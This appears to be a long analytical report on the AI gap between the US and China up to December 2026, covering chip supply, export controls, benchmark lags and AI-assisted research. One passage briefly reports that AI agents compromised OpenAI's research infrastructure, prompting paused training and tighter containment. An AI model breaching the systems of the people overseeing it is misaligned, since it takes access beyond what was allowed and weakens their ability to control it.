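But Chinese companies also rented about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad. Counting all of them as new in 2026, which overstates the increase, lowers the ratio to between 8 and 9 to 1. If the gap was already tenfold, it would then have stayed about the same. The calculation omits smuggled chips, licensed sales and smaller Chinese chipmakers on the Chinese side, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves on the American side. Even so, Chinese companies have rented enough compute from foreign clouds to determine whether the national gap grew.

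This makes the November rule a serious threat to Chinese labs. The research company IDC projected that China would have 1,037 exaFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Tao, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. Adding Huawei's 2026 production and the rented capacity brings the total to just under 3 million, about a third of it rented. If Chinese labs lost all the rented compute and their best models used about a third less compute as a result, they would fall about two months further behind at recent rates of progress. They would also lose part of the growth they expected in 2027.

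### Signs of a shortage in November 2026

On 15 November DeepSeek began restricting its free chatbot. Users could no longer continue a long conversation after 72 hours without activity, and the chatbot read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of long files. DeepSeek told users that insufficient compute was the reason, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). Some users replied that they would pay for a subscription if DeepSeek lifted the limits.

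Caixin also reported that Chinese labs were updating their models more slowly and looking for growth in office software and tools for agents. The same month, Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed a flagship model and that Moonshot was leaving more time between releases.

DeepSeek's limits began four days before the new export rule took effect, so the rule can't explain them. They are evidence of a shortage that already existed, though mainly of chips for serving users. A lab can protect a training run by cutting its free service, so a shortage may affect its best model last. The slower releases are less clear evidence of a shortage, because a model with trillions of parameters takes longer to train than a smaller one, and a company that needs revenue may choose to spend its time on products.

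Chinese AI companies are less short of money than they were. Huxiu reported in August that DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) from outside investors and was seeking the same amount again. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly wanted to spend the money within six months. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, and Alibaba planned to sell HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI.

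The Chinese labs' revenue has not kept up with this fundraising. Huxiu estimated that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together earned a little over $2 billion a year from AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned more than $100 billion. American labs can therefore pay for much more of their compute from sales. Investors already value the leading Chinese labs at a higher multiple of revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic, which may make it harder for the Chinese labs to raise more money.

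DeepSeek and Z.ai are each building gigawatt-scale data centres. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, a gigawatt of power for computing equipment could run 910C chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. With the newer 950DT, the figure would be only about 270,000, because the measure doesn't count that chip's faster 4-bit arithmetic. With either chip, the site would be less than half the size of Colossus 2 today. Filling two such sites would take from 60% to slightly more than 100% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output.

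China can supply the electricity that AI data centres need. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap in AI. Cheap, plentiful power makes inefficient chips more practical to run, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. Electricity could matter more if American construction slowed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in data centres fragile because limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain new projects. For now, China's chip shortage is a tighter constraint than these limits on American construction.

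### Western labs that had the chips and fell short

Compute alone is not enough to put a company at the frontier. Meta's Prometheus and SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 have each been the world's largest AI data centre, and SpaceX now has Colossus 2 as well, but Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Meta's Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth, in favour of a closed model, and by 2026 it was working on a new generation. Meta could read DeepSeek's papers and had far more chips, so Llama 4 is some evidence against the claim that a richer lab stays ahead by adopting the same methods. But Llama 4 came out only three months after DeepSeek's R1, about as long as a single training run takes, so Meta had little time to use what DeepSeek had published.

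SpaceXAI doesn't have this excuse. Epoch AI judged that Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably got less performance from their training compute than rival models did. This is one reason the best American model at a given date is not always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, so a lab with better models is using chips that SpaceXAI owns.

Chinese labs have had similar disappointments. Ho guessed that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was also inefficient for its size. A smaller compute advantage doesn't determine how the leading labs rank either. Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but by July 2026 both had models ahead of Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

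These cases weaken the fourth premise, that more compute produces more capable models, for individual companies. A lab can waste its compute on a poor design, bad data or failed experiments, and buying more chips won't correct those mistakes. The cases weaken the forecast about countries less, because it needs only one Western lab to combine good methods with a large budget. The United States has had at least five labs with enough chips to try, and three of them have succeeded.

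Every national total still includes the chips of the other two. A tenfold American advantage in chips therefore overstates the leading labs' advantage, unless those labs can rent the other chips, as Anthropic has done.

### Amodei's "millions of chips"

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the major American labs had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and he expected the gap to grow greatly. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are at least 34 times DeepSeek's reported stock in January 2025. DeepSeek has presumably bought more since, so the present ratio is smaller, but it would need well over half a million H100-equivalents, several times the number at Horinger, to cut OpenAI's lead to threefold.

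He also expected several American companies to have the millions of chips that he thought transformative AI would require. Nvidia's 2026 output is large enough to supply them, though OpenAI's known capacity is still slightly under 2 million H100-equivalents.

Whether China has crossed Amodei's threshold depends on which chips count. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by March 2026 and has made many more since, so China has millions of AI chips. But Amodei wrote that the chips would cost at least tens of billions of dollars, which suggests he meant chips with Nvidia's prices and performance. By that standard, China barely qualifies, with just under 3 million H100-equivalents even when the chips it rents abroad are included. Dozens of companies share that total, and the largest Chinese sites each hold only around 100,000.

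## Whether the leaders' own models widen the lead

Amodei thought a temporary American lead might last because AI systems would eventually help to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. A lab would then need chips both to train its models and to run those models to do research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that companies with more compute could use more of the best AI for their own research. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed fixed. He thought the gains at the time were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

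### How automated research could widen the gap

An AI research agent is a model that works through a task by itself, writing code, running experiments and using the results to decide what to try next. A lab with a stronger model gets more useful work from each agent, and a lab with more chips can run more agents and more of the experiments they propose. If the agents find better training methods, the lab's next model and the agents built on it are stronger.

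The formula for the lag in months gives a rough estimate of the possible effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, and that for both, compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold each year. Suppose also that agents then double the pace of the leader's research, so its methods improve ninefold a year (3 × 3), and that the follower learns none of the extra methods.

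| Time since the speed-up began | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10-fold | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | 30-fold | 11 months | 15 months |
| 2 years | 90-fold | 14 months | 20 months |

In the first year the backward-looking lag hardly changes, because a faster leader passed the follower's present level more recently. The forward-looking gap, which matters more for Amodei's unipolar world, grows by five months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026. He estimated that Moonshot's model was about six months behind, closer than earlier Chinese models had been, but added that "the months are denser now."

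If leaks let the follower learn every method three months after the leader, the leader's advantage would level off at about 17-fold, and both gaps would settle at about nine months, slightly less than at the start. In this example, automated research therefore widens the lead only if the leader can keep its new methods secret for much longer than three months, or if the follower lacks the chips to use them.

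### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated in November that the company's agents had completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

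In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

OpenAI's researchers use these agents heavily. The median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Over 250 working days, the October rate would come to $600,000 a year, well above the about $350,000 that a junior research scientist there earns. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but the agents still occupy chips, and a lab with few chips would have to take them from training or from customers.

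In October, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. More running time doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's flagship models, they credited people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pre-training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

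The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. Claude also generated some of the ratings behind the figure.

### Has progress sped up?

The best evidence that these agents make models improve faster comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

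*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. A factor of 1.4 is about the overall speed-up in the example above, where only research on methods became twice as fast.

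Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently believes rivals could use what it has learned, so part of its lead depends on secrecy.

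Released models show less sign of a recent speed-up. According to Epoch AI, the best released model's ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the graph.

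Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The October statement deserves more weight because it was based on an internal index of capability, which had risen at a steady rate.

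Labs can automate a lot of work without moving much faster if something else holds them back. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on work that AI can't speed up, and each result needs both. Even if writing code took no time, they would only double their output. Thomas Kwa of METR has used this kind of bottleneck argument to estimate what a rise in code output implies for the speed of research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

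OpenAI identifies compute as another bottleneck, which may matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. That would favour American labs, because a Chinese lab could have excellent agents proposing experiments but too few chips to run them. If judgment about which experiments to run is scarcer than compute, agents help both sides less and a lab's lead depends more on its people.

None of these labs has automated its research. Owen (2026) concluded in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI can't yet automate this work, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. This is compatible with METR's finding, since an assistant can speed up a researcher without replacing one. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027.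 His projection is very uncertain because it relies on a rapid rise over a short period.

### Restricted, delayed and unreleased models

Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the final version. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations. The public first got a model of similar strength on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. scaling01 put the two at about 161 and 160 on the ECI. So for three and a half months, Anthropic may have been doing research with a model that no Chinese lab could study or rent.

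A comparison based on public releases leaves out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Chinese labs have this delay too, so the comparison understates the American lead only by the difference between the two sides' delays. scaling01 thought American labs' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true gap. The US government also runs a voluntary 30-day review of new models before release, and Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 to it.

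Leaving out Mythos Preview doesn't change K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 scored well below it and the American models closest to K3's score were older. But the omission makes the American lead in points look smaller and the leaders' progress look slower. Anthropic's ECI trend rises by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and by 18 without it.

Government action and safety tests have held back other American models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters.

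When K3 came out in July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were already holding back stronger models, partly because of legal uncertainty. He presumed that GPT-6 had finished training and argued that nobody would have talked about China catching up if GPT-6 had been on sale. OpenAI later disclosed that it was running RL experiments on Astra-class models by late July, days after K3's announcement. This partly supports him, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was holding back a finished model.

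When a lab keeps a model private, rivals can't distill from it or use it to help with their research. By contrast, a Chinese lab that reaches Claude through a proxy could use it to write and debug experiments as well as to collect training data. The lab that built the private model can still use it for both.

That advantage disappears if the lab can't safely use the model itself. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

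These interruptions were short compared with a lag of several months. A longer slowdown could matter more, and Amodei now wants one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that he has called for coordination on "pacing the frontier". A slowdown by American labs alone would give Chinese labs time to close the gap, while an equal slowdown in both countries would increase the lag in months.

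### Research work by Chinese models

Chinese labs can also use their own models for research, for example to write GPU kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out each operation. Researchers test a new model design in a series of experiments, and standard software often runs unfamiliar designs slowly. A better kernel runs the same experiment in less chip time, which is especially valuable to a lab that is short of chips. On KernelBench, a test of kernel writing, scaling01 placed K3 at the frontier alongside Fable 5.

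Moonshot's engineers are also still finding better methods. The company says changes to K3's design, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, but has not said how much of that work its own models did.

Chinese models do worse on long tasks, which Mowshowitz considers more relevant to automating AI research. On UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. It got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Hacking is only a rough stand-in for research, but both require an agent to plan, recover from mistakes and keep going without help.

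A lab whose models lag also benefits later from using them. If a Chinese lab's agents were seven months behind OpenAI's and were given the same work, they would have completed about 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, as OpenAI's did in March. The Chinese lab would still get faster as its agents improved, but OpenAI would have had better agents throughout.

The follower may also be unable to run as many agents as the leaders. After K3's launch, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. A company can give research priority over customers, but Moonshot needs the income from customers to pay for more chips.

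### Knowing what works

A follower can avoid some of the leader's failed experiments. If the leader's agents test 100 ideas and five work, a rival that knows which five needs to test only those. scaling01 says Chinese models improved so quickly on the Artificial Analysis index partly because the frontier gives followers a general direction.

Rivals rarely learn exactly which ideas worked. For example, they know that OpenAI had new insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI hasn't published them. When o1 came out, rivals only needed to know that large-scale RL was worth trying. But many small improvements found by agents would be harder to infer from the finished model, so automated research might make secrecy more effective.

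On the other hand, today's agents may be more useful for copying than for discovery. They do best on well-defined tasks, and researchers complain mainly about the agents' judgment in choosing what to pursue. A lab trying to reproduce a known result already knows much of what to pursue. Its agents can try many versions of the method and compare each result with the leader's published scores.

Mowshowitz believes that China's government has deliberately chosen to follow closely and spread the results widely, although he says he has no inside information. He thinks that switching to a strategy of taking the lead would be difficult and expensive, and would take a while even if American labs paused. Knowing what works helps a lab catch up, but a Chinese lab that reached the frontier would have to start choosing its own directions.

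## What the measurements show up to December 2026

Compute, shared methods, distillation and automated research all affect how far the best Chinese models lag behind the best American ones, a gap that outsiders can observe. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its capabilities index (the ECI) since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

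That count ends in late 2025, while the table covers the two years since R1. For models evaluated by Epoch AI, the lag is based on the release dates of the American models just weaker and just stronger than the Chinese model. scaling01 used the same method for Kimi K3.

| Chinese model | Release date | American model matched | Lag | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Between o1-mini and o1 | 1–4 months | Epoch AI |
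| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 3–4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Weaker than o1 | 8 months or more | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Between Grok 4 and GPT-5 | about 6 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |
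| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01, from ECI data |
| MiniMax-M4 | 3 December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Artificial Analysis |

These figures are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, runs from 142.8 to 147.0. The lag would be about eight months if the true score were at the bottom of that range, and about four months if it were at the top.

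### From R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking

R1, which came out just after reasoning models appeared, had the shortest lag in the table. American labs then scaled up RL. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8 on the ECI, more than 7 points above R1. DeepSeek's May update to R1 gained only about 2 points.

Alibaba made up most of the difference in July with a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which scored 145.3. Chinese scores then stopped rising for the rest of the year, with Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2, released between September and December, all scoring between 144.6 and 145.3. In the same months, the best American score rose from 147.4 with Grok 4 to 150 with GPT-5 and 154 with Gemini 3 Pro. By 1 December, the lag was about seven and a half months.

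This fits Amodei's account of a "crossover point", but it is only one episode, and other explanations are possible. Epoch AI later revised the scores, putting V3.2 at 146.5, which makes the plateau slightly less flat.

DeepSeek V3.1 looks worst in the table, but the table probably overstates its lag of eight months or more. Epoch AI scored it at 138.5, below both versions of R1, though the interval around that score, 135 to 143, includes both R1 scores. CAISI tested the same three models and considered V3.1 the best. V3.1 solved 54.8% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 44.6% for the May version of R1 and 25.4% for the original, according to a table CAISI published in December 2025.

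CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them. The difference was largest in software and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks, according to CAISI. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said this showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". The evaluation did not estimate how many months behind DeepSeek was, and DeepSeek was not China's best lab at the time, according to Epoch AI's scores.

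In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Its results were very uneven. Compared with Anthropic's Opus 4, which was five and a half months older, K2 Thinking scored 5 points higher on doctoral-level science questions and almost 18 points higher on competition mathematics. It also narrowly beat GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament. But it scored 10 points below Opus 4 on software repair and 16 points below on CVE-Bench, a hacking test. On the ECI, K2 Thinking was slightly ahead of Opus 4.

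A Chinese lab could therefore truthfully claim in November 2025 that it had matched a six-month-old American model, and an American official could truthfully deny it, because they would have been talking about different skills. Agent work was the Chinese models' weak point in late 2025 and remained so a year later.

### The first half of 2026

Epoch AI's later update compares open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar in practice because the strongest open models were Chinese. Epoch AI reports that from January 2026 the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points.

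A fall from seven months to four would be a large improvement, but a four-month lag is hard to reconcile with an 8-point gap. Epoch AI notes that 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that advance. At the usual American pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months.

The scores of individual models also suggest a longer lag. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January, a level GPT-5 had passed almost six months earlier. Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April, five months after Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. CAISI put the lag at six months for GLM-5.2 and eight for V4 Pro. Most comparisons from the first half of 2026 therefore give a lag of five to eight months. Epoch AI's margins of error are wide enough that the lag could still be four months, but the evidence that it shortened is weak.

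The gap in points did not shrink either. In December 2025 the best Chinese model was almost 9 ECI points behind Gemini 3 Pro. The gap averaged 8 points over the following months.

Z.ai claimed a smaller gap for its GLM-5.2. It placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then about three weeks old. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model in coding, but found it much weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

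CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking, where it resembled Opus 4.6, which was about four months old. The hacking result depends on which tests CAISI ran, as its result for V4 Pro did, but it does not suggest that every Chinese model was especially far behind in hacking.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

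Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence against the view that the American lead was secure. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, behind only Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Fable 5 was then 37 days old and GPT-5.6 Sol was seven days old. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* gives K3's average cost per task as $0.95, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

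Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, and that the gap was now "approaching a matter of weeks". Axios also declared America's "commanding lead" gone, but added that American labs had newer systems coming that could restore some of it.

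Moonshot itself claimed less, describing K3's performance as approaching that of Fable 5, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

Some of the best-known replies to K3 were about how Moonshot had built it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called it "a very good model" and said distillation could not explain its performance, even though OpenAI had blamed distillation for China's progress. Chan, the Brookings specialist, wrote that K3 showed Chinese capabilities were real. Neither comment settles how many months behind K3 was, since a lab can do excellent original work and still be five months behind.

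scaling01 answered the question of timing more directly. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI usually rise together, so he first used K3's index score to predict its ECI score and got 158.3. When he calculated the ECI score from K3's benchmark results instead, it was only 155.5. His readers had guessed 158 to 159. The difference of almost 3 points is worth more than two months at the American pace. K3 was thus better on the Artificial Analysis tests than its general ability would suggest, either because Moonshot had aimed at such tests or because they happen to suit the model.

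Mathematics was one of K3's weaker subjects. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

UK AISI and the American CAISI found the widest difference in their joint assessment. K3 scored 32.2% at exploiting flaws in browser software, against 76.2% for the leading American models. The score includes credit for partial progress. The most serious result is full control over what the attacked program does. K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average.

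On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly available American models had already done so, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI describe their results as preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability depends on a single benchmark.

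Fedasiuk's claim that K3 had "caught up" was right for some of the work people pay for, but not for K3 as a whole. It held on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, and for building websites, where K3 led. But K3 was about five months behind on the broader ECI and at least seven months behind on the hardest mathematics.

The near-tie on the index was also brief. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third place to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. This fits scaling01's suspicion in July that American labs were holding back stronger models. A drop in rank is weak evidence of the size of the gap, because only a point or two may separate several models. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in the same story, still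 considered the gap "narrow and fragile".

### Why the percentage gaps fell

The lag stayed at several months, but the gap in performance fell to a few percent. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models had performed 10% to 15% worse than American ones over the year to mid-2026. The gap dropped to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that it was down to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

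A percentage gap can fall like this even if the lag in months stays the same. Consider a Chinese model that always scores 8 ECI points below the best American one, a lag of about seven months. When the American model is at 150 and the Chinese one is at 142, they would score about 72% and 33% on ARC-AGI, one of the tests behind the index, so the Chinese model would do 54% worse. A year later, after both have gained 14 points, they would score about 98% and 90%. The Chinese model would then do 8% worse, but it would still be about seven months behind.

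The cause is the ceiling at 100%, and the gap opens again when harder benchmarks replace the easy ones.

In CAISI's results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview depends heavily on the test. On doctoral-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, so the Chinese model scored less than 2% lower. On PortBench, it scored 41.7% to Mythos Preview's 80.1%, which is 48% lower. Averaging many tests with close scores and a few with large gaps gives a small percentage gap, however many months behind the Chinese model is.

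V4.1 Flash is an even clearer example because it brought Bloomberg Intelligence's figure down to 3%. A few weeks later, Artificial Analysis included it in a new test of how well AI systems do research without help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and V4.1 Flash scored 13%, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

Both the June and October figures also followed a major Chinese release, when the gap is near its smallest. Stanford's 2.7% for March comes from users' votes, so it does not belong in the same series.

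Bloomberg Intelligence's figures are still evidence that Chinese models had become nearly as good as Western models at the tasks in its comparison, which matters to customers who need only those tasks. In the 30 days to early October, V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the ECI, where the longest lag since 2023 was 14 months and the shortest since K2 Thinking has been more than four. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, was more cautious in the same article, judging Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

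### The new index and the models of December 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced its index on 27 October 2026. In the new version, tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the total, up from 45%, and four complex agent tasks make up 55%. Some tests belong to both groups. These changes make it harder to raise a score by training on similar questions, and they give more weight to the kind of work where Chinese models had been weakest.

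On the day of the change, the best American model scored 58 and the best Chinese one 46. By 8 December the scores were 65 and 47. The top ten models were all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Rank on 8 December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 65 |
| MiniMax-M4 | 12 | 47 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 13 | 47 |
| Qwen4 Max | 15 | not given |
| GLM-5.4 | 16 | 42 |

Huxiu's article compares the 18-point gap with a 4-point gap in January, when Kimi K2.5 ranked fifth in the world. This exaggerates the change, because the January figure comes from the old index. On the new index, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 over six weeks in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models. That is a short period, and one strong Chinese release could reverse much of the change.

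The new index confirms that the small gaps of the summer depended on the choice of tests. A Chinese model that was 3% behind on one measure in early October was at least 21% behind on another before the end of the month, and the gap could not have grown that much in three weeks.

To convert the 18-point gap into months, we would need to know when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new index. Some of the gap may reflect the choice of agent tasks. But cheaper American models also beat every Chinese model. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. In July, K3 was slightly cheaper than OpenAI's best model.

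Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. Huxiu dates its release to 2 December, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) had already reported it on 26 November. The flagship Z.ai had planned, GLM-5.5, has about 3 trillion parameters and was due in November. A person familiar with the matter said Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but that the new American rule on rented chips might delay it until early 2027 or later.

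The most pessimistic recent estimate came the next day. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, Chinese chips and software that are still maturing, and the crackdown on distillation. He based this warning about future models on those pressures, not on a test showing that Chinese models were nine months behind in November.

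The reported delays make a nine-month lag plausible. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, and people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that this could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its computing power abroad. Suppose a lab is five months behind when it releases a model. If its next model takes six months, the lab will be 11 months behind just before that release and eight months behind on average. If the next model takes a year, the average rises to 11 months.

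Those figures are for a single lab. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because another lab may release a better model in the meantime, as MiniMax did in December. The lag would average nine months only if most of the leading Chinese labs were delayed. Nine months would be within the range of the past few years, since the lag has been as long as 14 months.

### How the forecasts did

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Before R1 came out, a forecasting crowd run by RAND gave a 30% chance that a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three within a year. R1 did so in January 2025. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The crowd scored (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. But events with a 30% chance happen often, so one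 miss is weak evidence about the crowd's judgment.

The same event led others to expect too much of Chinese models. Heim predicted in April 2025 that they would probably match American ones by the end of that year, but they ended the year almost 9 points and more than seven months behind on the ECI.

On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median estimate was that China would lag the US by 11.6 months in producing a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The lag depends on which American model it is measured from. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, from February 2025, used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the lag is measured from Grok 3, a Chinese model should have reached the threshold by early February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the largest Chinese models of 2025, used only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by a speculative estimate, and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used less than half of that. The estimate of 11.6 months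 was therefore probably too short.

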